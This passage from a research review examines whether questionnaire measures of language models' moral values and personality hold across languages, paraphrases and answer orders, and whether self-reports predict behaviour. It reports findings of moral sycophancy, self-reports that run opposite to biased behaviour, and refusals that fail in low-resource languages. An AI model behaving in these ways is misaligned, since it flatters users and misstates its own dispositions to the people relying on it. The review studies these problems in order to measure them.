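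*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* also compares raw averages, with newer models. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. One questionnaire was the original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Purity, loyalty and authority scores tended to be higher in Chinese, and fairness scores lower. A general preference for high numbers in Chinese would have raised fairness scores too, so it can't explain this pattern.

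Missing answers are a more plausible alternative explanation. After up to five attempts per item, the models gave no valid answer to 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. Across both languages, 27% of answers were missing for loyalty and 22% for purity, two of the foundations whose scores seemed to rise in Chinese. Each foundation score averages only the answered items, so missing answers alone could have changed it.

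The researchers also compared each item's scores between the two languages, but they state that these contrasts are not conventional differential item functioning (DIF) because they did not adjust for a latent trait. The contrasts therefore can't separate shifts in individual items from changes in the models' underlying trait levels. Response bias is easier to check with these data than with Aksoy's because the personality and social dominance questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. Researchers could use those items to estimate each model's bias in each language and test whether it predicts the shifts on the moral items.

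### Agreement with people's judgments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how well models' verdicts matched human ones. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, moral dilemmas from four benchmarks in six languages. Two of the benchmarks originated in English and one in Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people supplied judgments separately in each language. The study scored the models by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning closer agreement with the human labels.

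| Language | F1 on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

English did not always come first. On the Chinese benchmark, models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

Farid and colleagues argue that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can be the main reason for the gaps on UniMoral. The separately collected judgments support that argument but don't rule out poor comprehension or response bias. If two verdicts are equally common among the labels, a model that always gives the same verdict gets a weighted F1 of 0.33, about the same as the Hindi score. A strong bias towards one answer could therefore produce such a score without any distinctive moral view. The human labels may also be noisier in some languages. When people are almost evenly split, the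 majority verdict depends heavily on who happened to answer, and no model can match it reliably.

The study also found that models' explanations were more alike across languages than their verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common. This evidence comes from the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which another model classified. Similar explanations don't establish that the dilemmas measure the same latent variable in each language.

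In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini moral questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study in the same wording that people in each country had read. This is a useful control because an odd translation could affect both the people and the model, although not necessarily by the same amount. The researchers compared raw averages for each country.

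The model's answers were closest to people's in English-speaking and Western European countries. This could reflect the values the model expresses or how well it handles the questions in the languages spoken there, and one model is too few to show whether the pattern is general. On cheating on taxes, taking bribes and avoiding fares, the model gave ratings near the bottom of the 10-point scale in almost every language, while people's averages varied more. Ratings this close to the end of the scale can hide differences in how strongly the model condemns an act.

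### Which questions depend on language

Averaging over a questionnaire hides which questions' answers change. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) examined 24 questions from the European Values Study separately. It used human translations into eight European languages and combined each translation with all 120 orders of the five answer options, two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt, giving 5,760 prompts per question. The study screened more than thirty open models on ten of the questions, then gave all 24 to the seven most consistent models.

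They compared the influences on the answers using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature of the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer. They grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, so the maximum uncertainty was 1.58 bits. Depending on the model, knowing the language reduced uncertainty by 0.19 to 0.35 bits on average, and knowing the order of the options reduced it by 0.21 to 0.26 bits.

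Labat and colleagues conclude that language was more informative than order in all seven models. They used a normalised measure because 120 orders split the answers into small groups, which inflates the raw figure. That inflation is only about 0.03 bits by a standard approximation. Once it is subtracted, language and order are about equally informative in five models, and language is clearly more informative only in the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

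The effect of language varied widely between questions. The table gives averages over the seven models, in bits.

| Subject of the question | Total uncertainty | Removed by knowing the language |
|---|---|---|
| Needing a job to develop one's talents | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| Children's duty to care for ailing parents | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Putting work before spare time | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| Whether same-sex couples are good parents | 0.54 | 0.15 |
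| Preferring men over women for jobs | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Qwen2.5-72B's most common answer to the question about jobs and talents was "agree" in three languages, neutral in four and "disagree" in one. In all eight languages, all seven models disagreed with preferring men for jobs. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models' answers more uniform on discrimination than on work and family.

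The table only partly supports a contrast between questions that depend on language and questions that don't. Knowing the language can't remove more uncertainty about an answer than there was to begin with, and it removed roughly 40% of that uncertainty for both the first question and the last. Translation could also have shifted the near-unanimous items, because it can weaken a model's strong disagreement with a statement without changing the answer.

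Every order of the options appears in every language, so a preference for the first option can't systematically favour "agree", but it can still create an apparent language effect. A model that always chose the first option in Czech but not in French would spread its Czech answers evenly over the five options. Its answers would then differ between the two languages even if its views did not. The design also has only one translation per language and no paraphrases, so it can't separate the effect of the Czech language from that of one Czech wording.

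### Separating language from national perspective

A question in Japanese may lead a model to answer as it thinks a Japanese person would. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) varied the language and the requested perspective separately. It gave ten models 63 items from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, in 11 languages and four versions:

1. the local language, with no requested perspective
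2. the local language, answering as "a human"
3. the local language, answering as a person from the matching country
4. English, answering as a person from that country

The third and fourth versions use the same perspective in different languages, while the second and third use different perspectives in the same language. The first and second are harder to compare because the second also includes an instruction not to repeat that the model is an AI.

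Asking models to answer from a country's perspective brought their answers closer to those of its people than changing the language did. Asking for that perspective in the local language worked no better than asking in English. All ten models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

These comparisons use raw item answers and their averages. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, so a tendency to choose the middle of the scale could help explain the last result. That tendency would bring a model close to any country whose averages are also near the middle.

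Even official translations were not always equivalent. The English survey asks about "having casual sex", the German version about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A lower rating in Arabic could mean that the model expresses stricter views in that language, or that it is answering a question about extramarital sex. The researchers noticed the difference but kept the official wordings. Vicario and colleagues also used this survey's questions on casual sex.

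### Control scenarios and institutional experience

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a possible cause of differences between languages. People may talk about bribery or tax evasion more tolerantly where officials are corrupt and laws are poorly enforced, and models may learn this tolerance from their texts. Six models rated the acceptability of such acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

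The first study named the institutional setting openly, and its 48,128 ratings gave no support to the hypothesis. The second compared three kinds of scenario:

- 15 explicit scenarios, which stated that an institution had failed
- 15 ambiguous scenarios, in which institutions mattered but the text left their condition open
- 9 control scenarios about private matters, such as deceiving a friend

For each scenario, Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings. In the planned main test, ratings of ambiguous scenarios did not vary significantly more between languages than ratings of explicit ones (*p* = 0.086). They did vary more than ratings of control scenarios (*p* = 0.007). The differences between languages were modest, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.34 points for the ambiguous scenarios.

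The control scenarios play a similar role to anchor items. If models gave higher ratings in Hindi overall, they would rate the controls higher too, so a uniform response bias should not make the ambiguous scenarios vary more across languages than the controls. But the controls' average ratings were closer to the bottom of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between languages.

Translation may also have affected the comparison. The control and explicit scenarios had two translations in each language, one direct and one more natural, while the ambiguous scenarios had only a direct one. If the control averages combined both translations, some chance effects of wording would cancel. If those effects were independent between the two translations, the resulting spread would be about 30% smaller than in the ambiguous scenarios, even if institutions had no influence. GPT-4o, one of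 the tested models, also produced most of the translations.

Powdthavee then tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose communities differed more in corruption, rule of law and press freedom. For the ambiguous scenarios, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 (*p* = 0.033) when Powdthavee excluded Chinese, partly because content moderation may distort answers in that language. That explanation is plausible, but Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the results and describes the analysis as exploratory. Any of the nine languages could have been excluded in the same way, so the *p*-value overstates the evidence.

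The study compares raw item averages, so it does not rule out differences caused by how an item is translated. For example, a phrase for "informal payment" might suggest a customary gift in one language and a bribe in another. Ratings of that scenario would then differ even if the models were equally tolerant of corruption in both languages.

### Newer models

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a forum post from early 2026, reports a small, informal test of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model scored a list of topics from 0 to 100 in four languages, with 20 samples per combination. In Arabic, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi. The two larger models varied more between languages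 than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

These scores are hard to interpret because the question combined two judgments, asking how "important and positive" each topic is for society, and didn't specify which society. If a model takes an Arabic prompt to be about Arab societies, it could rate religion as more important there without changing its own values. The post warns that translation is imperfect and that its results don't prove that models have a coherent set of values for each language.

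*Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, which collected its main data in April 2026, found that GPT-5.4's profiles differed least between Chinese and English, although GPT-5.4 was one of the models that varied most in the forum test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the languages were different and most of the questionnaire items in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* asked models to describe themselves instead of rating social topics. But they show that a single score for how much language affects a model would be misleading.

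### Reanalysing one dataset for invariance

*LLMs and Cultural Values* is a good candidate for reanalysis because its 332,640 answers are public and it includes 12 repeats of every prompt. Researchers could start with its ten items from the World Values Survey's section on ethical norms, which covers topics such as casual sex and uses one scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable". Answers to these items may depend on a common latent variable, permissiveness, but researchers would need to test that.

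The first step is to estimate variance components from the version with no requested perspective, treating the ten models as respondents and the 11 languages as conditions. A large item × language component would suggest that particular translations had shifted, while a large respondent × language component would suggest that particular models had changed their answers more generally. The repeats with the same temperature and system prompt would provide the noise estimate.

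Next, researchers could look for item shifts by comparing versions three and four, which keep the national perspective constant. For item *i* and a set of anchor items *A*, the estimated shift is

$$D_i=(\bar x_{i,\text{local}}-\bar x_{i,\text{English}})-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}(\bar x_{a,\text{local}}-\bar x_{a,\text{English}})$$

Here *x̄* is the average rating over models. The table gives invented results for an Egyptian perspective.

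| | In English | In Arabic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual sex | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Average of the anchor items | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

The estimated shift is −1.2 − (−0.2) = −1.0. A shift this large would fit the narrower Arabic wording, but models might also express a stricter view of casual sex in particular when answering in Arabic. Researchers would need a second Arabic translation, closer to the English, to separate these explanations. If the shift disappeared with it, the wording would be the likely cause.

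Choosing anchors would be difficult. The original researchers chose these ten items partly because countries differed strongly on them, so the items may be unusually sensitive to language. A reanalysis should therefore report the shift under several sets of anchors. Only the test of the casual sex item could skip the correction for multiple comparisons, because the translations already give a reason to expect a shift there.

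These data can only partly test for response bias. On Hofstede's importance items, 1 means most important, while on the ethical items higher numbers mean that an act is more acceptable. A stronger preference for high numbers in one language should therefore make models appear to value things less and tolerate acts more in that language. This is a rough check because the two sets of items differ in content. A proper test would present the same items with the scale in both directions.

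The dataset can't support a convincing test of equal loadings. Ten models are too few, and several come from the same families. Pairing each model with each of the ten non-American perspectives would give 100 respondents who answer in both English and a local language, but if answers from the same model correlated at 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 18 independent respondents. As with other personas, the latent variable would also describe how models portray people.

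A new study could keep the 10 items and 11 languages but test 100 models from many families. With two independent wordings in each language, two scale directions and two repeats, each model would give 880 answers. The total would be 88,000, about a quarter of the number the original study collected.

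## What a pass or a failure says about how values are represented

When a questionnaire fails an invariance test, or a model's verdicts change under rewording, the result alone doesn't show why. Each of the five main explanations predicts a different pattern in the answers.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The rewording changed the question | Most models shift on the same item, in the same direction | Show people both versions, and write a second rewording |
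| The model has a response habit | Shifts follow the position or direction of the options, even on non-moral items | Reverse the scale, and add reverse-keyed and non-moral items |
| The case is near a decision boundary | Verdicts flip mainly on items where repeated answers were already split | Compare the probability of each verdict before and after |
| The model holds different values in different contexts | The model shifts on many items about one value | Try new items, new descriptions of the context and a task in that context |
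| No common latent variable exists | Items correlate weakly even in the original wording | Compare two runs of the original, and try a second type of item |

More than one explanation can apply to the same data. For example, a strong response habit can hide the absence of a common latent variable.

### Separating the explanations

A human baseline can help show whether a rewording changed the question. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues had 150 people in the United States answer questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality in the original wording and in a paraphrase. They gave the same versions to 17 models, most of which kept their answers about as often as people did. The standard was lenient, because a model failed only if it was less consistent than nearly everyone in the human sample. The comparison used overall rates, so people and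 models may have changed their answers to different items.

Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect, even though the question stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. If a model's answers survive paraphrasing but change when the scale is reversed, the likely cause is a response habit. Bias estimates from forward- and reverse-keyed items can measure how strong that habit is.

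Closeness to a decision boundary explains why a verdict flipped, but not what caused the shift. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of "acceptable" by 0.5 on every item. An item that the model called acceptable 55% of the time falls to 43%, so its usual verdict flips, while an item at 95% falls only to 92%. Either a response habit or a change in meaning could have caused this shift.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested how often models change their judgment of which of two arguments is better when the order is reversed, and compared these flips with how strongly people preferred one argument. For the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the flip rate fell from 16.6% on near-ties to 2.6% on the clearest pairs. For a much smaller version, it fell only from 35.1% to 22.7%. Most of the larger model's flips were therefore on close pairs, while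 the smaller model must have had another problem, such as a preference for one position or limited ability to compare arguments.

A model whose values depend on context can still pass an invariance test, because the test allows its latent standing on a value to differ between contexts. It would fail if, for instance, a workplace framing lowered its standing on honesty and also brought in a second value, such as loyalty to an employer, that affected only some of the items. In either case, a real shift in values should reappear with new items and new descriptions of the workplace, whereas an effect of one particular wording should disappear. If the shift is real, the model should also act differently in workplace tasks.

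It is harder to distinguish context-dependent values from the absence of a common latent variable, since models may change places between conditions in both cases. The answer depends on how reliable the scores are within each condition. If *r* is the correlation between models' scores in two conditions, and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of those scores, the estimated correlation between the models' latent standings is

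$$r_{\text{latent}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}$$

Suppose the models' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.2. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the latent correlation is 0.25, so each condition measures differences between the models well, but those differences are only weakly related across conditions. If both reliabilities are 0.2, the latent correlation is 1, so a single variable could underlie both conditions, even though the scores are mostly noise. If the reliabilities are close to zero, the items have almost nothing in common and the formula is useless.

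Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 statements about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and 60 multiple-choice scenarios about the same 12 tendencies. Models' statement scores and scenario scores had an average correlation of −0.07. Models may describe themselves differently in the two formats, or the scenarios may have no latent variable in common. There were only five scenarios per tendency, so unreliable scenario scores could also explain part of the result.

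### Consistency without better judgment

Passing a rewording test doesn't mean a model judges well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for the answers it judged best, so the training rewarded the quality of arguments rather than consistency between verdicts.

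| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the framing of a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The flips come from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. Training halved the flips but barely changed the tendency to side with the narrator, which the study calls moral sycophancy. Accuracy on the fables fell by a statistically significant 3.1 percentage points.

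The model may have become more consistent because it became more decisive. Hedged or indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of replies to everyday problems. A model that leans more strongly towards one verdict is nearly undecided on fewer dilemmas, so reversing the options changes fewer of its answers, whether or not those answers are good.

The gain also did not carry over to comparing arguments written by people, where the trained model flipped on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples reduced its flips on the ambiguous dilemmas more than training did, to 2.1%. The examples also lowered moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. Four random examples cut flips to 4.3% and left moral sycophancy at 48.8%.

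These results come from one small model and a single run of each kind of training, so they don't show how often consistency and good judgment diverge in larger models. But the problem applies to any invariance test. Suppose a model always sides with the narrator, and every dilemma in a questionnaire has a narrator who did something wrong. The model could give the same lenient verdicts in every paraphrase, language and option order. The test would expose this habit only if the researchers also included a change of viewpoint.

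### Test scores that don't match behaviour

Researchers can also check whether a test score predicts what a model does. Jung and colleagues paired each of their three questionnaires with a task:

- **Sexism:** writing reference letters for male and female candidates. The researchers counted gender-stereotyped words, such as those praising warmth.
- **Racism:** recommending neighbourhoods in American cities to users who differed only in race.
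- **Morality:** giving advice on dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another in plausible ways. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47, and two other correlations also had the expected sign. But the scores' correlations with behaviour in the tasks were either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved in a more biased way tended to have less biased scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth in letters for women. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism but show a larger racial gap in their housing recommendations.

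The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. With 17 unrelated models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the plausible relationships between questionnaires fall just short. Several models also came from the same families, and only 16 could do the tasks, so the study could easily have missed a modest positive relationship between scores and behaviour.

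The tasks may also measure something different from the questionnaires. Agreeing that "Women are too easily offended" expresses hostility, while describing a woman as warm in a reference letter reflects a stereotype that may involve no hostility. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about sensitive topics trigger safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter does not. If so, the questionnaire mainly measures how a model responds to offensive statements. Its results could be consistent under every paraphrase and still predict little about the letters.

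### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies asked the wrong questions. Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific actions only weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.2. They therefore compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. For a card game about risk, for instance, they asked each model how carefully it intended to turn over the cards.

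They tested 11 models on four tasks and calculated correlations within each model, across about 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations in the other.

| Task | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Correlation with self-report, separate conversations | Correlation of behaviour between the two versions |
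|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting stated confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Resisting group pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing on the first three tasks, even in the same conversation. The specific questions did much better, but on the group pressure task they stopped predicting behaviour when the task moved to a new conversation. The models' self-reports on that task were fairly similar in both versions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one version was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Answering the questions had apparently changed how the models then behaved. This disposition therefore depends on context, which a questionnaire given on its own could not have revealed.

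On implicit bias, behaviour was almost identical in both versions, and stronger self-reported intentions to avoid bias predicted more stereotyped answers. The self-report score would therefore mislead anyone who took it at face value, though it would still be useful to someone who knew the relationship was reversed.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relationship across separate conversations. Having the models play personas made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the relationship in any other model.

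These findings are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues because the two studies compare different things. Kocielnik and colleagues show that settings that raise a model's self-report can also raise the matching behaviour in that model. Jung and colleagues asked whether higher-scoring models behave differently from lower-scoring ones. An invariance test with models as respondents also compares models with each other, so Jung and colleagues' kind of evidence is more relevant to it.

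### Attempts at better items

Some researchers have tried to replace human questionnaires with items closer to what models do. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum or an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and also completed Schwartz's 21-item value questionnaire. A reply became an item for a value, such as security, if people who cared more about that value rated the reply as more similar to their own thoughts.

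This method avoids guessing which value a text expresses, and such guesses can be inaccurate. When researchers asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed particular values, only about 11% of the replies correlated with the intended value. In samples from two existing datasets, 5% and 10% of items matched their original labels.

The method also produces some false matches. With 520 replies and ten values, the researchers tested 5,200 correlations and kept the 549 that were significant at the 5% level and larger than 0.3 in size. With 46 raters, about 4% of correlations, or roughly 220 of the 5,200, would pass this filter even if replies and values were unrelated. Up to two fifths of the matches could therefore be due to chance. Repeating the ratings with new people would show which matches recur.

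Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate the replies. Most models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition. But the researchers had validated the items on people, not against models' behaviour.

Contreras went further by deriving both the items and their grouping from language models. The 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the statements gave five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When he compared two halves of the runs, the congruence of every factor was at least 0.957. High congruence was to be expected, because the same models produced both halves and their average answers hardly changed between runs. Leaving out one developer at a time is a better check. Most factors remained similar, but the congruence of verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

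He also collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings.

| Factor | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 |

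The average observed correlation was 0.09, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.18. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, which makes it the most informative case. People saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' own descriptions didn't reflect them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

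The result for verbosity is uncertain because its confidence interval included zero, and the models' self-reports barely predicted how many words they wrote. With only 25 models, the study can't rule out moderate relationships on single factors. Still, it weakens the argument that self-reports fail only because researchers borrowed human concepts.

Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges. On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three judge models and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. A researcher who had used only the judge models would have called the scale valid.

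### What internal measurements add

If answers are unreliable guides, researchers may be able to measure a trait inside the model instead. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, did this for the Big Five personality traits in three small open models. They instructed each model to show a trait, to avoid it, or to answer neutrally, and recorded its average internal activations in each case, written here as *h*₊, *h*₋ and *h*₀. The share of the distance from "avoid" to "show" that the neutral state covers is

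$$c=\frac{(h_0-h_-)\cdot(h_+-h_-)}{\lVert h_+-h_-\rVert^2}$$

Another model scored the replies written to show the trait (*s*₊) and to avoid it (*s*₋), and the final score is

$$\hat s=s_-+c\,(s_+-s_-)$$

For example, if the two sets of replies score 90 and 20, and the neutral state lies 40% of the way from the lower-scoring set to the higher-scoring one, the trait score is 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48.

Across ten sets of prompts, this score varied less than questionnaire scores or ratings of open-ended answers. For extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, its standard deviation was 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for open-ended answers.

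Low variation doesn't make a measurement correct, since a method that always returned 50 would not vary at all. The four methods gave average extraversion scores of 58, 74, 39 and 51 for Llama-3-8B, and nothing in the study shows which is closest to the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues claim only that their method reduces variation, not that its absolute scores are right.

Changing a representation and observing the effect gives stronger evidence. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter model for internal features that respond to personality. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one high and one low in the trait. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active on 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they heavily paraphrased the text, the numbers were 349 and 20. For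 neuroticism, the gap between the high and low counts fell from 274 to 151.

They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model gave advice. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and weakening it lowered the share to 40%. Changing the openness feature had almost no effect, and the share of open choices stayed between 52% and 54%. The same changes also affected the model's performance on social tasks that did not ask about personality.

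This is good evidence that some features respond to meaning rather than particular words and can influence answers. It doesn't establish that the same features cause ordinary differences in answers between wordings or between models. The researchers selected features partly because changing them altered the model's answers. The study tested one model, only in English, and didn't cover moral values.

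Studies of refusal show that recognising harm and refusing a request can be separate inside a model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmfulness could be read from models' internal activity across 23 languages, even where the models failed to refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that one model represented harm similarly in English and several Indian languages, and that this representation was largely separate from the internal change that accompanied refusal.

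Refusal may be less uniform across languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the representation of refusal closely resembled the English one in only one of the low-resource languages tested. Oppong and colleagues also found little overlap between English and four African languages in how models separate harmful from harmless requests. Harm can still be readable in many languages, because a small shared component can be enough to tell the two kinds of request apart.

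### Why invariance and shared representation can come apart

A refusal test could be invariant between English and Korean even if no model used the same internal mechanism in both. This could happen if each developer trained refusals separately in the two languages but put equal effort into both. Models from more careful developers would then refuse more in each language, so the items would correlate, and their loadings and intercepts could be equal across languages, in which case the test would pass. The latent variable would be the developer's effort, which describes how the models were made and need not correspond to any one thing inside them.

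Conversely, a test can fail even if every model uses one mechanism for both languages. Suppose models refuse whenever an internal signal of danger is strong enough, but a slang term in three of the requests makes the English versions seem more dangerous than the Korean ones. Those three items would show DIF. If models instead needed a stronger signal before refusing anything in Korean, every item would shift together and the test would pass. The estimated average tendency to refuse would be lower in Korean, even though the models recognised danger equally well in both languages.

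The mismatch arises because factor models describe how answers vary between respondents, while a representation is part of a single respondent. To connect the two, researchers would need to measure the same internal quantity in many language models and check whether it predicts each model's position on the latent factor. They would then need to change that quantity within a model and check whether its answer to each item shifts in proportion to that item's loading, under both wordings. No known study has done this for moral items.

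### Realist and predictive readings

Researchers disagree about what a latent variable is. Realists take it to be a real attribute of the language model that causes its answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes the strict version of this view that Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Lin warns that good reliability statistics do not establish what the score refers to. For example, a model that agrees with "I worry about the future" may have nothing like the lasting self that anxiety presupposes in people.

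On the predictive reading, a latent variable is a summary that helps predict other answers and behaviour. This reading implies nothing about what happens inside the model. It is compatible with Ye and colleagues' definition of a construct as a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and with Jung and colleagues' argument that a test has little use if its scores don't match behaviour.

| | Realist reading | Predictive reading |
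|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Changing the attribute inside the model changes the score | The score predicts new answers and behaviour |
| Meaning of a failed invariance test | The wordings may measure different attributes, or the same one on different scales | Predictions from one wording may not carry over to the other |
| Meaning of a pass | The same attribute could be responsible for both sets of answers | Researchers may be able to pool the wordings, after checking the predictions |

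Under the predictive reading, a pass still doesn't guarantee that the same score predicts the same behaviour under both wordings. Let *x*′ be a respondent's score converted to the scale of the latent variable, *μ* the average latent standing in that condition and *ρ* the reliability. If standings and errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the respondent's standing is

$$E(\theta\mid x')=\mu+\rho\,(x'-\mu)$$

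The less reliable a score is, the closer the estimate of a model's latent standing should be to the average. Suppose the reliability is 0.6 and the models' average standing is 0.5 lower under the second wording. The same score then implies a standing that is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 lower under that wording, even if the questionnaire is perfectly invariant. If behaviour depends on the latent standing, predicting it from the score requires a different intercept for each wording. The psychometrician Roger Millsap analysed this conflict between invariant measurement and invariant prediction in 1997.

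Realists can object that a purely predictive score may stop predicting without warning. If a refusal score predicts behaviour only because careful developers also train their models well in other ways, a new training method could end that correlation. Knowing the mechanism would give some reason to expect the prediction to hold in new situations.

Defenders of the predictive reading can reply that a language model's answers may have many interacting causes, with no single attribute behind them, so the realist standard may be impossible to meet. People also make good use of scores whose causes are unclear. As a compromise, Lin suggests defining new constructs that play the same theoretical role as human ones but allow for different mechanisms. Lin also argues that stronger claims should require more evidence. Using a model to label texts may require only accuracy and reliability, while describing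 the model itself as anxious requires much more.

Researchers need different evidence for different claims. To report that a model will refuse about 95% of a certain kind of request after paraphrasing, they need accurate predictions on new paraphrases, but they don't need to explain how the model works internally. Claiming that the model has the same concern for harm in English and Korean requires evidence that one attribute drives the answers in both languages. Existing questionnaires rarely show that predictions hold on new paraphrases, and internal studies have so far provided only partial evidence of a shared attribute, mostly for personality traits in small models.
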